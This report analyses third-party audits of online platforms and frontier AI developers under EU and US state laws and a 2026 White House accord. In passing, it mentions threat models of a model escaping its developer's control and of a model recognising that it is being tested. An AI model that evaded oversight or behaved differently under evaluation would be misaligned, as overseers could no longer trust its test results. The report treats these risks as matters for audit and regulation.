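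An auditor can describe its independence more narrowly than the law does. FTI Consulting declared in its *Independent Audit* (2024) of X that it had used only staff who had not worked on any X matter for at least 12 months. Article 37 restricts the whole firm, but the declaration would be true even if colleagues outside the audit team had been advising X. This doesn't show that FTI broke the rule, as it also reported checking for conflicts of interest.

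The auditor grades the platform's compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative grade makes the overall opinion negative. The European Commission's detailed rules (2024) require reasonable rather than limited assurance.

Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor must also recommend improvements. The platform then has one month to set out what it will do. It can reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures. It must publish the audit and its reply within three months of receiving the audit.

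Only the Commission can force a platform to follow an auditor's recommendations. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe how the auditor FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub argued that checking every visitor's age would push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument, but Pornhub again refused to introduce the checks.

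### How the platforms did

EY, KPMG and Deloitte carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which were published in late 2024, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). FTI audited X, and the smaller firm Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* noted that many of the large firms already had relationships with the platforms.

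Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, written by KPMG staff, reports that in 2024 every audit except Wikipedia's included a negative conclusion. In 2025, 19 of 23 platforms received a negative overall opinion. The pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive one, and Snapchat received "positive with comments". Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because the Commission was investigating their compliance with so many of their duties.

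These overall opinions are not very informative, since a platform that sent some notices late gets the same result as one that failed half its duties. Grades for individual duties are more useful. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that positive grades rose from 72% to 79% between the two rounds, while negative grades fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG, one of the auditors, calls this steady improvement.

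Some of the improvement may come from how KPMG calculated the percentages. The three grades add up to 100% in both years, so KPMG must have left out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If auditors fail a platform on 12 of 100 duties one year and decline to judge six of those the next, the share of negative grades falls from 12% to about 6.4% (6 of 94), even if the platform changes nothing. KPMG's summary doesn't show how much of the actual fall happened this way.

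Auditors failed platforms much more often on precise duties than on vague ones. In 2025, 43% of platforms received a negative grade on promptly telling people who had reported content what the platform had decided and how to challenge it. Only 5% received a negative grade on identifying systemic risks, and auditors reached no conclusion for another 18%. Auditors can count late notices, but they have no agreed standard for what a diligent risk assessment must contain.

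### Facebook's definition of "frequently"

The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, but it doesn't define "frequently". Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, shows how EY handled vague terms like this when it audited Facebook. EY copied the text of the law as its audit criterion and added Facebook's own definition where there was one. Facebook's threshold for a 24-hour block was seven violations in a year, so someone who posted manifestly illegal content every two months would never reach it.

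EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. EY therefore tested whether Facebook followed its own reading of the law. The hypothetical bank's auditor might reasonably apply the bank's own limit on misleading answers, because the bank made that promise voluntarily, but letting a company decide what a law requires of it is harder to defend.

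The audit at least made public a definition that had been an internal rule, so regulators and researchers can now argue that seven violations is too many.

Holznagel accepts that auditors would sometimes disagree if they interpreted the law themselves, and thinks the disagreement would help to settle what the law means. But auditors already apply different standards without saying so. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on the duty to let users label paid promotions. All eight passed, although their auditors seemed to understand the duty differently. From the auditors' side, Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes* reports that platforms also interpreted terms differently. Guidance from the Commission would help both auditors and platforms interpret the law more consistently.

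### How auditors examined algorithms and risks

A recommender system is software that decides which posts, videos or products a person sees. Platforms must explain its main parameters and offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. At YouTube, EY inspected the documentation and code and concluded that the main parameters matched YouTube's public description. EY used this deep access to answer a narrow question, because a description can be accurate even if the system steers teenagers towards harmful videos.

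EY said it gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms. KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn included similar statements. EY explained that algorithms may not work as intended and may repeat their programmers' biases. Holznagel calls this a white flag, and he is right that such doubts are a reason to test an algorithm rather than exclude it from the audit.

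Auditors might have found other problems if they had used the apps more thoroughly. Campaign groups had complained that the option without profiling on Facebook and Instagram didn't stay switched on, but EY didn't mention this. Holznagel also found that auditors described their tests too abstractly to show which screens, devices or types of user they had covered.

Results for recommender systems improved sharply in 2025. No platform received a negative grade, while a year earlier between 13% and 25% had received one, depending on the duty. KPMG found that many platforms still gave too little detail about how much weight each parameter carries. For example, a user might learn that a video app considers "watch time" and "interests", but not whether watch time counts for 10% of the ranking or 90%.

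Platforms must also assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and children. Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. For example, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer rules on when to carry out an extra assessment before launching a risky feature, but didn't identify any feature that should already have had one.

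FTI was more willing to criticise the content of X's assessment. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people, which it counted as a protection. FTI expected X to also consider whether leaving the posts up created risks, and wanted it to assess each recommender system fully. FTI gave X negative grades both for how it assessed systemic risks and for how it reduced them. No other auditor failed a platform on either duty in the first round.

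### X's two auditors and the Commission's ruling

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about the law, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It replaced FTI with BDO for the next audit. Article 37 limits how long a platform can keep the same auditor, but it doesn't stop a platform from replacing one after a single critical report.

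BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gave no conclusion on ten duties that the Commission was investigating, including the duties on systemic risks for which FTI had given X a failing grade. It gave positive grades, some with comments, on 51 others. For the remaining 14, X reported no relevant events during the audit period, so BDO examined only the design of X's procedures.

One of those 14 was the duty to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content. X had no relevant events in ten months, which is surprising because FTI had referred a year earlier to suspensions for illegal content. X may have interpreted the duty narrowly. The terms of BDO's audit made X responsible for "making interpretations" and setting benchmarks.

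In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching three duties, its first ruling of this kind. The table compares the Commission's findings with those of the two audits.

| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't deceive users through design | Negative: X had no reliable process for spotting manipulative designs | No conclusion | Breach: the paid blue checkmark deceived users |
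| Keep a public, searchable archive of advertisements | X complied, but should improve the search function | No conclusion | Breach: the archive was not properly searchable or reliable |
| Give researchers access to public data | Summary discussed only requests made through regulators, of which there were none | No conclusion | Breach: X put unnecessary obstacles in researchers' way |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Negative on how X assessed and reduced them | No conclusion | Not decided; investigation continued |

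FTI and the Commission both found that X had failed on deceptive design, but for different reasons. FTI criticised the lack of a process for reviewing designs. According to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026), the Commission objected to a particular design, the checkmark, which increased users' exposure to scams. X could have introduced a good review process for future designs and still kept the checkmark.

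FTI noticed that the search function in X's advertising archive was awkward but treated this as an inconvenience, whereas the Commission treated problems with searching as part of a breach. In *Commission Decision* (2025), the Commission replied to an argument that X had based on the audit's conclusions, and it found a breach despite the favourable audit.

A single ruling is not enough to measure FTI's accuracy, but it shows that even the most critical of the first auditors could pass something the regulator considered unlawful. BDO avoided contradicting the Commission by not answering on the disputed duties, which made its audit useless for assessing them.

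Rulings like this could give auditors the benchmarks they lack, but only if auditors can read them. The Commission had not published the decision when Tech Policy Press' *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* analysed it. The text is available on a US House of Representatives committee's website.

### Whether auditors may decline to judge

BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, a coalition of audit firms that also includes EY, KPMG and Deloitte. Under this guidance, auditors should often give no conclusion on a duty while the Commission is investigating it. In the first round, auditors declined to judge how Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress had handled systemic risks.

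The auditors argue that the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects they also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel replies that Article 37 contains no such exemption, and that EY itself said Facebook had cooperated fully.

Holznagel has the better argument. Auditors give opinions on the evidence they have, since someone else may always hold evidence they haven't seen. They can warn readers about an open investigation, as FTI did by stating that its audit did not prejudge any proceedings.

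The AliExpress case shows what can be missed when an auditor says nothing. In July 2026 the Commission fined the company €550 million, the largest DSA penalty so far, for failing to assess and reduce systemic risks (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). AliExpress called the fine disproportionate. The Commission found that AliExpress had underestimated the number of illegal products on its site because it relied on a single measure that covered only part of its moderation (Ernicke, *Digital Services Act*). An auditor could probably have found that flaw by reading the risk assessment and asking how AliExpress had arrived at its estimate.

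The Commission said it chose reasonable assurance for the audits to ensure the "highest level of rigor and depth". But Albert wrote in December 2025 that it had not formally addressed auditors' refusals to give a conclusion. It now has an opportunity to do so in a six-week consultation on how the DSA is working, which it opened on 4 December 2026. *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026) describes the consultation as covering companies' compliance and the role of outside groups in enforcement.

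The review could also consider who is entitled to rely on an audit. X had to publish BDO's report, but BDO intended it only for X and the regulators, and accepted no responsibility to anyone except X. A parent who trusted the report's positive grade on protecting minors would probably have no claim against BDO if the grade was wrong.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not extend these yearly audits to AI in general. The providers of most high-risk AI systems assess the systems themselves, although people often claim that the Act requires outside audits.

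High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or decides who can borrow money. The hypothetical bank's mortgage model would be high-risk, but its chatbot for questions about fees probably would not. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

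For hiring and credit systems, the provider does this check itself. It reviews its quality management system and technical documentation, confirms that it developed the system as the documents describe, and signs a declaration of compliance. It can then apply the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU rules, without any outside testing. The provider must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system, and public authorities can investigate later.

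There are two main exceptions. Systems that identify or categorise people from biometric data, such as their faces, need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied suitable official standards. AI in a product such as a medical device follows the existing rules for that product, which often require a notified body. According to the Act's preamble, the use of outside assessors is limited at first, partly because assessors need more experience with AI.

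New York's law on hiring software requires an independent auditor, but the audit mainly has to report ratios between groups' selection rates. The AI Act covers many more of the risks of the same software but lets the provider assess its own compliance.

The 2024 text of the AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of the rules on high-risk systems, including those on hiring and credit, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Guides written before the proposal give the original dates, so the current version of the Act is a more reliable source for a company's deadline.

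The AI Act comes closer to outside scrutiny for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable ones have had to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives these providers one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

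Under that chapter, developers promise to have qualified, independent evaluators test these models, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip this if the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the required risk assessment, or if the developer fails to find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

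Both exceptions are sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could abuse them. It might offer little money and two weeks of access, receive no applications from qualified evaluators, and report that it had looked for one. The developer also makes the initial judgement that a new model is similarly safe, which an outside evaluator would want to check.

Even when no exception applies, evaluators working under the code assess a model rather than audit the company. The Act gives the Commission a stronger power, which is to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It also lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

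## State audit laws in Illinois, California and Virginia

Illinois now requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, which the EU's AI Act does not. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after the state's House passed it by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large developers, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the yearly audit a significant step further. In September, California enacted two laws on who may audit AI, but neither requires any company to undergo an audit. Virginia had already ordered a study of the idea in the spring.

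### Which developers Illinois covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to do that many.

The law requires audits only for large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $400 million in sales could train an equally powerful model without an auditor, but it would still have to publish basic information about the model. The law doesn't cover the hypothetical bank, whatever its revenue, because the bank rents its chatbot's model and didn't train it.

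From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition does not cover bias, privacy or flattery, so the audit will not check most AI ethics clauses.

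### Choosing the auditor

The duty to hire an auditor begins on the same day or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

The Act doesn't define "financial interest". The term presumably covers shares, but it may not cover consulting contracts, which were the problem in Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron. The Act also doesn't specify whether auditors can examine controls they helped to design.

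The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists, which is sensible because few organisations have expertise in both auditing and AI safety. But no public body checks the firm's competence beforehand, so the developer is the first to judge whether its own auditor is competent.

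### What the auditor checks

The audit covers compliance only with Section 10 of the Act. Section 10 sets out duties concerning the framework, the reports that accompany new models, and the summaries that developers send the state about risks from models they use internally. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported its incidents to the state. But the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor examining that procedure might find an unreported incident.

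The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. This is closer to the company-wide audit that Brundage and colleagues want than to a test of a single product. The audit also covers models that the public never sees, because the framework has to address risks from internal use.

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read the materials on site and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare a test result in one file with a release decision in another.

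The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or direct tests of the model, so an auditor and a developer could disagree about whether access to the model is reasonably necessary. The Act protects safety staff who report dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list the outside auditor among these recipients. An engineer who told the auditor about a skipped test might have to rely on another law for protection.

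### How far the audit reaches the model

The audit covers a model's behaviour mainly by checking whether the developer kept its own commitments. Suppose a developer's framework bars it from selling a model unless the safeguards block at least 99% of 5,000 test requests for help with biological weapons. The auditor finds that the latest model's safeguards blocked 4,930, or 98.6%, and that the company put it on sale anyway. This clearly breaches the Act, which requires developers to comply with their frameworks, and the auditor can find the breach in the records without rerunning the test.

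The Act requires a framework to describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and applies safeguards, but it doesn't set a threshold or specify how well the safeguards must work. If a company writes only that it "will consider whether its safeguards are adequate", the minutes of a meeting may be enough to show compliance. Auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act faced a similar problem when Facebook defined "frequently" for itself.

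A developer can also change its framework, and then has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The company with the 99% limit could therefore lower it to 98%, release the model the next day, and explain the change a few weeks later. The auditor could describe this sequence but might have no breach to report.

The ban on false statements gives the auditor another reason to examine the model itself. If a developer says publicly that its model can't help a novice make a pathogen, the auditor may need evidence for the claim, and the most direct evidence would be a test. But the ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so an auditor might only check that the developer had run a respectable test of its own.

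### The conclusion and the penalties

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 and explain any material deviations. The Act defines neither term. An auditor who counts commitments could find substantial compliance when a developer kept 39 of the 40 in its framework, but most readers would probably disagree if the broken one was to test models for dangerous abilities before release. The Digital Services Act's rule that one negative grade makes the whole opinion negative is crude, but it leaves auditors less room to be lenient with a client.

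The report must also name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe what it removed and why.

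State officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act still lets the developer redact it. Another provision exempts unredacted audit reports that the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some. Without an unredacted report, officials won't know much more than the public about what the auditor found.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have the audit done, publish a compliant report, or follow the framework. Private citizens can't sue under the Act. The Act also sets no penalty for auditors who do poor work, and it doesn't require developers to withdraw a model after an unfavorable report.

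These penalties are small for companies with revenue above $500 million. A developer that skipped its first audit could pay less in penalties than Brundage and colleagues estimate an AAL-2 audit would cost. The embarrassment of being sued by the state is probably the stronger deterrent.

### California's registry of auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Both assign duties to the state's Government Operations Agency. AB 1405 covers all auditors who check whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state AI law. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for auditors with special expertise in AI risks.

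The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. A covered audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs for its AI to comply with state law, so a purely technical test of a chatbot's accuracy might not be covered.

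Registration is weaker than licensing, in which a public body normally checks that people are competent before letting them practise. To register in California, an auditor gives its contact details, any certifications it holds, the state laws under which it works, a description of up to 500 words, and a written procedure that identifies the standards it applies. The law does not require an examination. The registry must state that a listing is not an endorsement, but auditors must show their registration numbers in advertisements, where customers could easily mistake them for a mark of quality.

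AB 1405 has stricter conflict-of-interest rules than Illinois. An auditor can't take a job if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and it can't evaluate a control that it materially designed or operated. A firm also can't assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the client in the previous 12 months. People working on the audit can't seek or accept a job with the client until it ends, but they can accept one the day after. The 2025 version of the bill would have made them wait a year.

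That version also barred auditors from disclosing a client's secrets except with written permission or in listed cases, such as a subpoena. The enacted text has no such rule, so clients will have to rely on contracts and other laws. It does require auditors to keep the documents that support their conclusions for at least ten years. A firm that audits the same controls for both states could have trouble with this, because Illinois lets developers forbid auditors to keep copies.

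Anyone can report misconduct through the registry's website, and auditors can't retaliate against employees who do so. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry, and refer the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement body. It must first give the auditor notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem.

Accountants must still register, but they meet the rules on independence and report content by following their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplicating rules that accountants already follow. However, two firms doing the same audit could be investigated by different bodies, and the Board has far more experience with accounting than with AI.

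The agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the registry. The law caps registration fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. To raise $5 million a year from fees, the agency would have to charge each auditor $250,000 if 20 registered, or $25,000 if 200 did. A large accounting firm could afford either fee, but the higher one could exclude a small specialist. The state could prevent this by paying part of the cost.

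### California's verification organisations

SB 813 requires the agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO is an auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing the measures and methods for doing so. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire an IVO to develop or sell AI in California. The scheme is therefore closer to accreditation than to the compulsory registry.

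Applicants must describe the tests they plan to use and show that they are competent. The agency must consider whether each applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest, and stays free of control by the companies it assesses. An IVO can charge the company a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also create procedures for suspending IVOs for reasons including misrepresentation, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses.

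Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding and governance. It doesn't have to report how many companies it assessed or how many did badly, though these numbers would help buyers tell a demanding IVO from one that passes everybody.

A 2025 version of the bill would have made certification a defence for developers in some lawsuits over injury or damage. Under the enacted version, a court can treat an audit against a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This rule seems better, since a developer shouldn't escape responsibility for a dangerous product just because an auditor missed the danger.

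Legislators also removed the provision that would have given auditors the most guidance on what to test. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the June draft would have created a commission to write minimum standards for compliance and more demanding standards for safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission's seven members could not have the expertise to set standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Under the final law, the agency must consult working groups and identify existing standards, which won't help auditors much in fields that have no standards yet.

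### Virginia's study

Virginia considered a licensing scheme before deciding to study the subject. As introduced, HB 797 would have let verification organisations apply for licences from the state's information technology agency, with an advisory board to help oversee them, according to VPAP (2026). Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, urged legislators to reject what it called a broad, mandatory system with no clear evidence that it would protect consumers. The bill's summary does not mention any duty on developers to hire a verifier, so "mandatory" may be an overstatement.

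The final version, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), directed the commission to evaluate whether the state should develop a framework for verification organisations. The commission had to consider the size of the risks, the cost, the practices of other states, and whether anyone can measure the risks well enough. It had to study licensing only if it recommended a framework. Its report was due by 1 November 2026.

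Fathom (2026), which promotes IVOs and sponsored SB 813, said Virginia was the first state to advance the idea through legislation. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, called the bill the first such law in the nation. Both descriptions are defensible, since Virginia was the first to order a study and California was the first to set up a scheme.

### The order of the dates

The three states didn't coordinate their timetables.

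| Date | Illinois | California | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2026 | | | Study due |
| 1 January 2027 | Large developers must have filed ownership and contact details with the state | SB 813 takes effect | |
| 1 January 2028 | Duties to publish a framework and hire a yearly auditor begin | Criteria for IVOs due | |
| 1 January 2029 | First yearly state report on AI incidents due | Registry due; unregistered people may no longer sell or conduct covered audits | |

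Illinois developers may therefore start hiring auditors up to a year before California has a registry. California's criteria for IVOs are due on the day the Illinois duty begins, but the agency will then need time to consider applications. An Illinois developer that chooses an auditor early may have neither list to consult.

The gap between the first published audit and the registry could be shorter. Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A developer could hire an auditor in December 2028, receive the report four months later, and publish it in May 2029. The framework duty also doesn't start until January 2028, so an audit in the first weeks would have at most a few weeks of compliance to examine.

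An auditor working only under the Illinois law probably doesn't need to join California's registry. But California has its own law requiring large developers to follow a safety framework, so an auditor who examines the same controls to check compliance with both laws probably does.

### Which "generally accepted auditing standards"?

The Illinois General Assembly requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the standards for auditing financial statements. They cover matters such as planning, evidence and reporting, and auditors use them alongside accounting rules that define correct accounts. Nobody has written generally accepted equivalents for frontier AI safety, and the Act doesn't direct anyone to write them.

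The phrase could still be useful. Financial auditors give reasonable assurance, so the Attorney General could argue that AI auditors in Illinois should be expected to do the same, although the Act doesn't specify a level of assurance. Accountants also have attestation standards for giving opinions on other subjects, and AB 1405 names these standards. An AI auditor could follow their general rules on evidence and take the criteria from Section 10 and the developer's framework.

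This would work well for questions that auditors can answer from records, such as whether a developer ran a test before release or published a change to its framework within 30 days. But auditors could still disagree about how much to check. An auditor who sampled five of a developer's 50 release decisions could easily miss breaches that another would find by examining all 50, and both might say they had followed accepted practice.

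The phrase is much less useful for deciding whether a safeguard is good enough. No accounting standard specifies how many times an auditor should try to trick a model into helping with a weapon, or what to conclude if the model seems to recognise the test. The first few auditors will have to decide, and their choices may become the "best practices" that later auditors follow. Since developers choose their auditors, the most lenient early ones could have more influence than they deserve.

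California's AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". This doesn't solve the problem, but it is more candid in allowing that appropriate standards may not exist.

### Does the profession exist?

In a letter opposing AB 1405, a bill to regulate AI auditors, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the current system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked comprehensive standards, robust rules for auditors' conduct, and enough resources for such complicated work.

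The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents software companies, also opposed the bill. In comments that CalMatters reproduces, it raised similar objections about standards, conduct and resources, and preferred impact assessments, which companies can carry out themselves. It argued that different risks call for different remedies, so California shouldn't create a general framework for auditors before identifying the problem the framework is meant to solve.

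The trade groups were right about the state of the field, but AB 1405 was an attempt to improve it, so this was an odd reason to oppose the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, California had repeatedly failed to enact audit requirements. An early version of its 2025 frontier AI law included a yearly audit, as did bills on chatbots for children and software that makes important decisions about people. The committee took the trade groups' letter as evidence that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who may audit and how. Progress will stall if legislators wait for an auditing profession before requiring audits while auditors wait for the requirement before investing in the profession.

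The enacted version of AB 1405 meets some of the trade groups' demands. It makes auditors answerable for misconduct and requires them to be independent, but it doesn't include the duty of confidentiality or the clear standards that the groups also wanted. The Business Software Alliance's doubt that outside audits are always the right tool is harder to answer. The Alliance is surely correct about a program that sorts office email, but the case for an outside audit is much stronger for a model that could help someone cause a thousand deaths, since the developer would otherwise be the only judge of its own precautions.

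Illinois also needs relatively few auditors. In a hypothetical case where the law covered ten developers and each audit took eight full-time specialists, 80 people could do all the audits. Few companies both train the models it covers and earn $500 million a year. Some of the necessary skills already exist, though rarely in one organisation. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, accounting firms audit large online platforms, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets competence rules for bodies that certify AI management systems.

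Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported AB 1405, expected people to become auditors once a market for audits existed. That happened under New York's law on hiring software, but some of the resulting audits had little value. The lack of standards is therefore a more serious problem for Illinois than the shortage of auditors.

### What supporters said

Supporters of the Illinois law mostly argued that the state should act before a disaster. Its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that AI could cure diseases and transform research but also carried catastrophic risks. She wanted safeguards in place before "a preventable catastrophe occurs".

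Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment organisation, backed both California bills as a framework for safety and accountability. It supported having the state set goals such as safety and privacy while qualified experts checked whether AI systems met them. It wrote in June, when SB 813 still included the commission that would have set the standards, so its argument fits the final law less well.

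OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that will be audited, publicly supported the Illinois bill. In California, Anthropic also supported AB 1405 and SB 813. CalMatters doesn't list OpenAI as a supporter or opponent of either bill. Anthropic called AB 1405 a "simple but important step" towards a supply of qualified auditors.

Anthropic has also asked for more than Illinois requires. The Assembly committee describes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for the government to block models that don't meet high safety standards. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would give evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and let them publish their own reviews with few restrictions. Illinois's law gives auditors access to materials but doesn't mention models, and it leaves publication to the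 developer.

### What support from future auditees shows

Support from OpenAI and Anthropic is good evidence that they consider the Illinois law acceptable. They have seen its terms on access, secrecy and cost, and they know better than outsiders what an auditor would find. Their support also weakens the claim that such audits are impossible, at least for companies with their resources.

But a company's support for an audit law isn't evidence that the audits will be strict. The company might support the law because it already does most of what the law requires, because it fears a harsher one, or because the law would give it an advantage over smaller rivals. A $1 million audit would cost a developer with $600 million in revenue about 0.17% of its revenue, but one with $20 billion only 0.005%. The revenue threshold spares the smallest companies this burden, but not those just above the threshold.

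Opposition from the Business Software Alliance doesn't show that the California laws are strict, because its members sell many kinds of software and AB 1405 could affect audits of any AI system. The Illinois law affects only a few developers. Some auditors also had a commercial interest in the bills, since rules that make their services more respectable could bring them customers. Eticas, which audits hiring software, supported SB 813, and the compliance auditor A-LIGN supported AB 1405.

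A developer's position on stricter terms would be more informative. Anthropic's proposal includes government or pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend on any one company. The Illinois law leaves developers the power to hire a lenient auditor, which a developer would give up if it also let someone else choose its auditor.

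## The 2026 White House accord and its auditor deadline

Six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, a year before the Illinois duty begins. They made the promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which their leaders and President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

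### Who signed

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for OpenAI. By then xAI was part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The same signatory therefore appears as xAI in reports from September and as SpaceX in the White House's December statement.

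Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed the text, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (2026). Microsoft's published rules for its product teams are far more detailed than anything in the accord, so a missing signature isn't evidence of weak controls.

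Semafor's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026) first reported that the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. The Next Web adds that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch while Huang gathered support. Meta, one of the companies to be audited, therefore drafted the terms of its own audit, having earlier refused to sign the EU's more detailed code of practice. The accord has fewer than 400 words and four substantive points, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Rivals could agree on a text that short within days, but it leaves the companies to decide most of what an auditor would need to know.

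### The four layers

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the accord. The accord's first layer is "robust internal controls" that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

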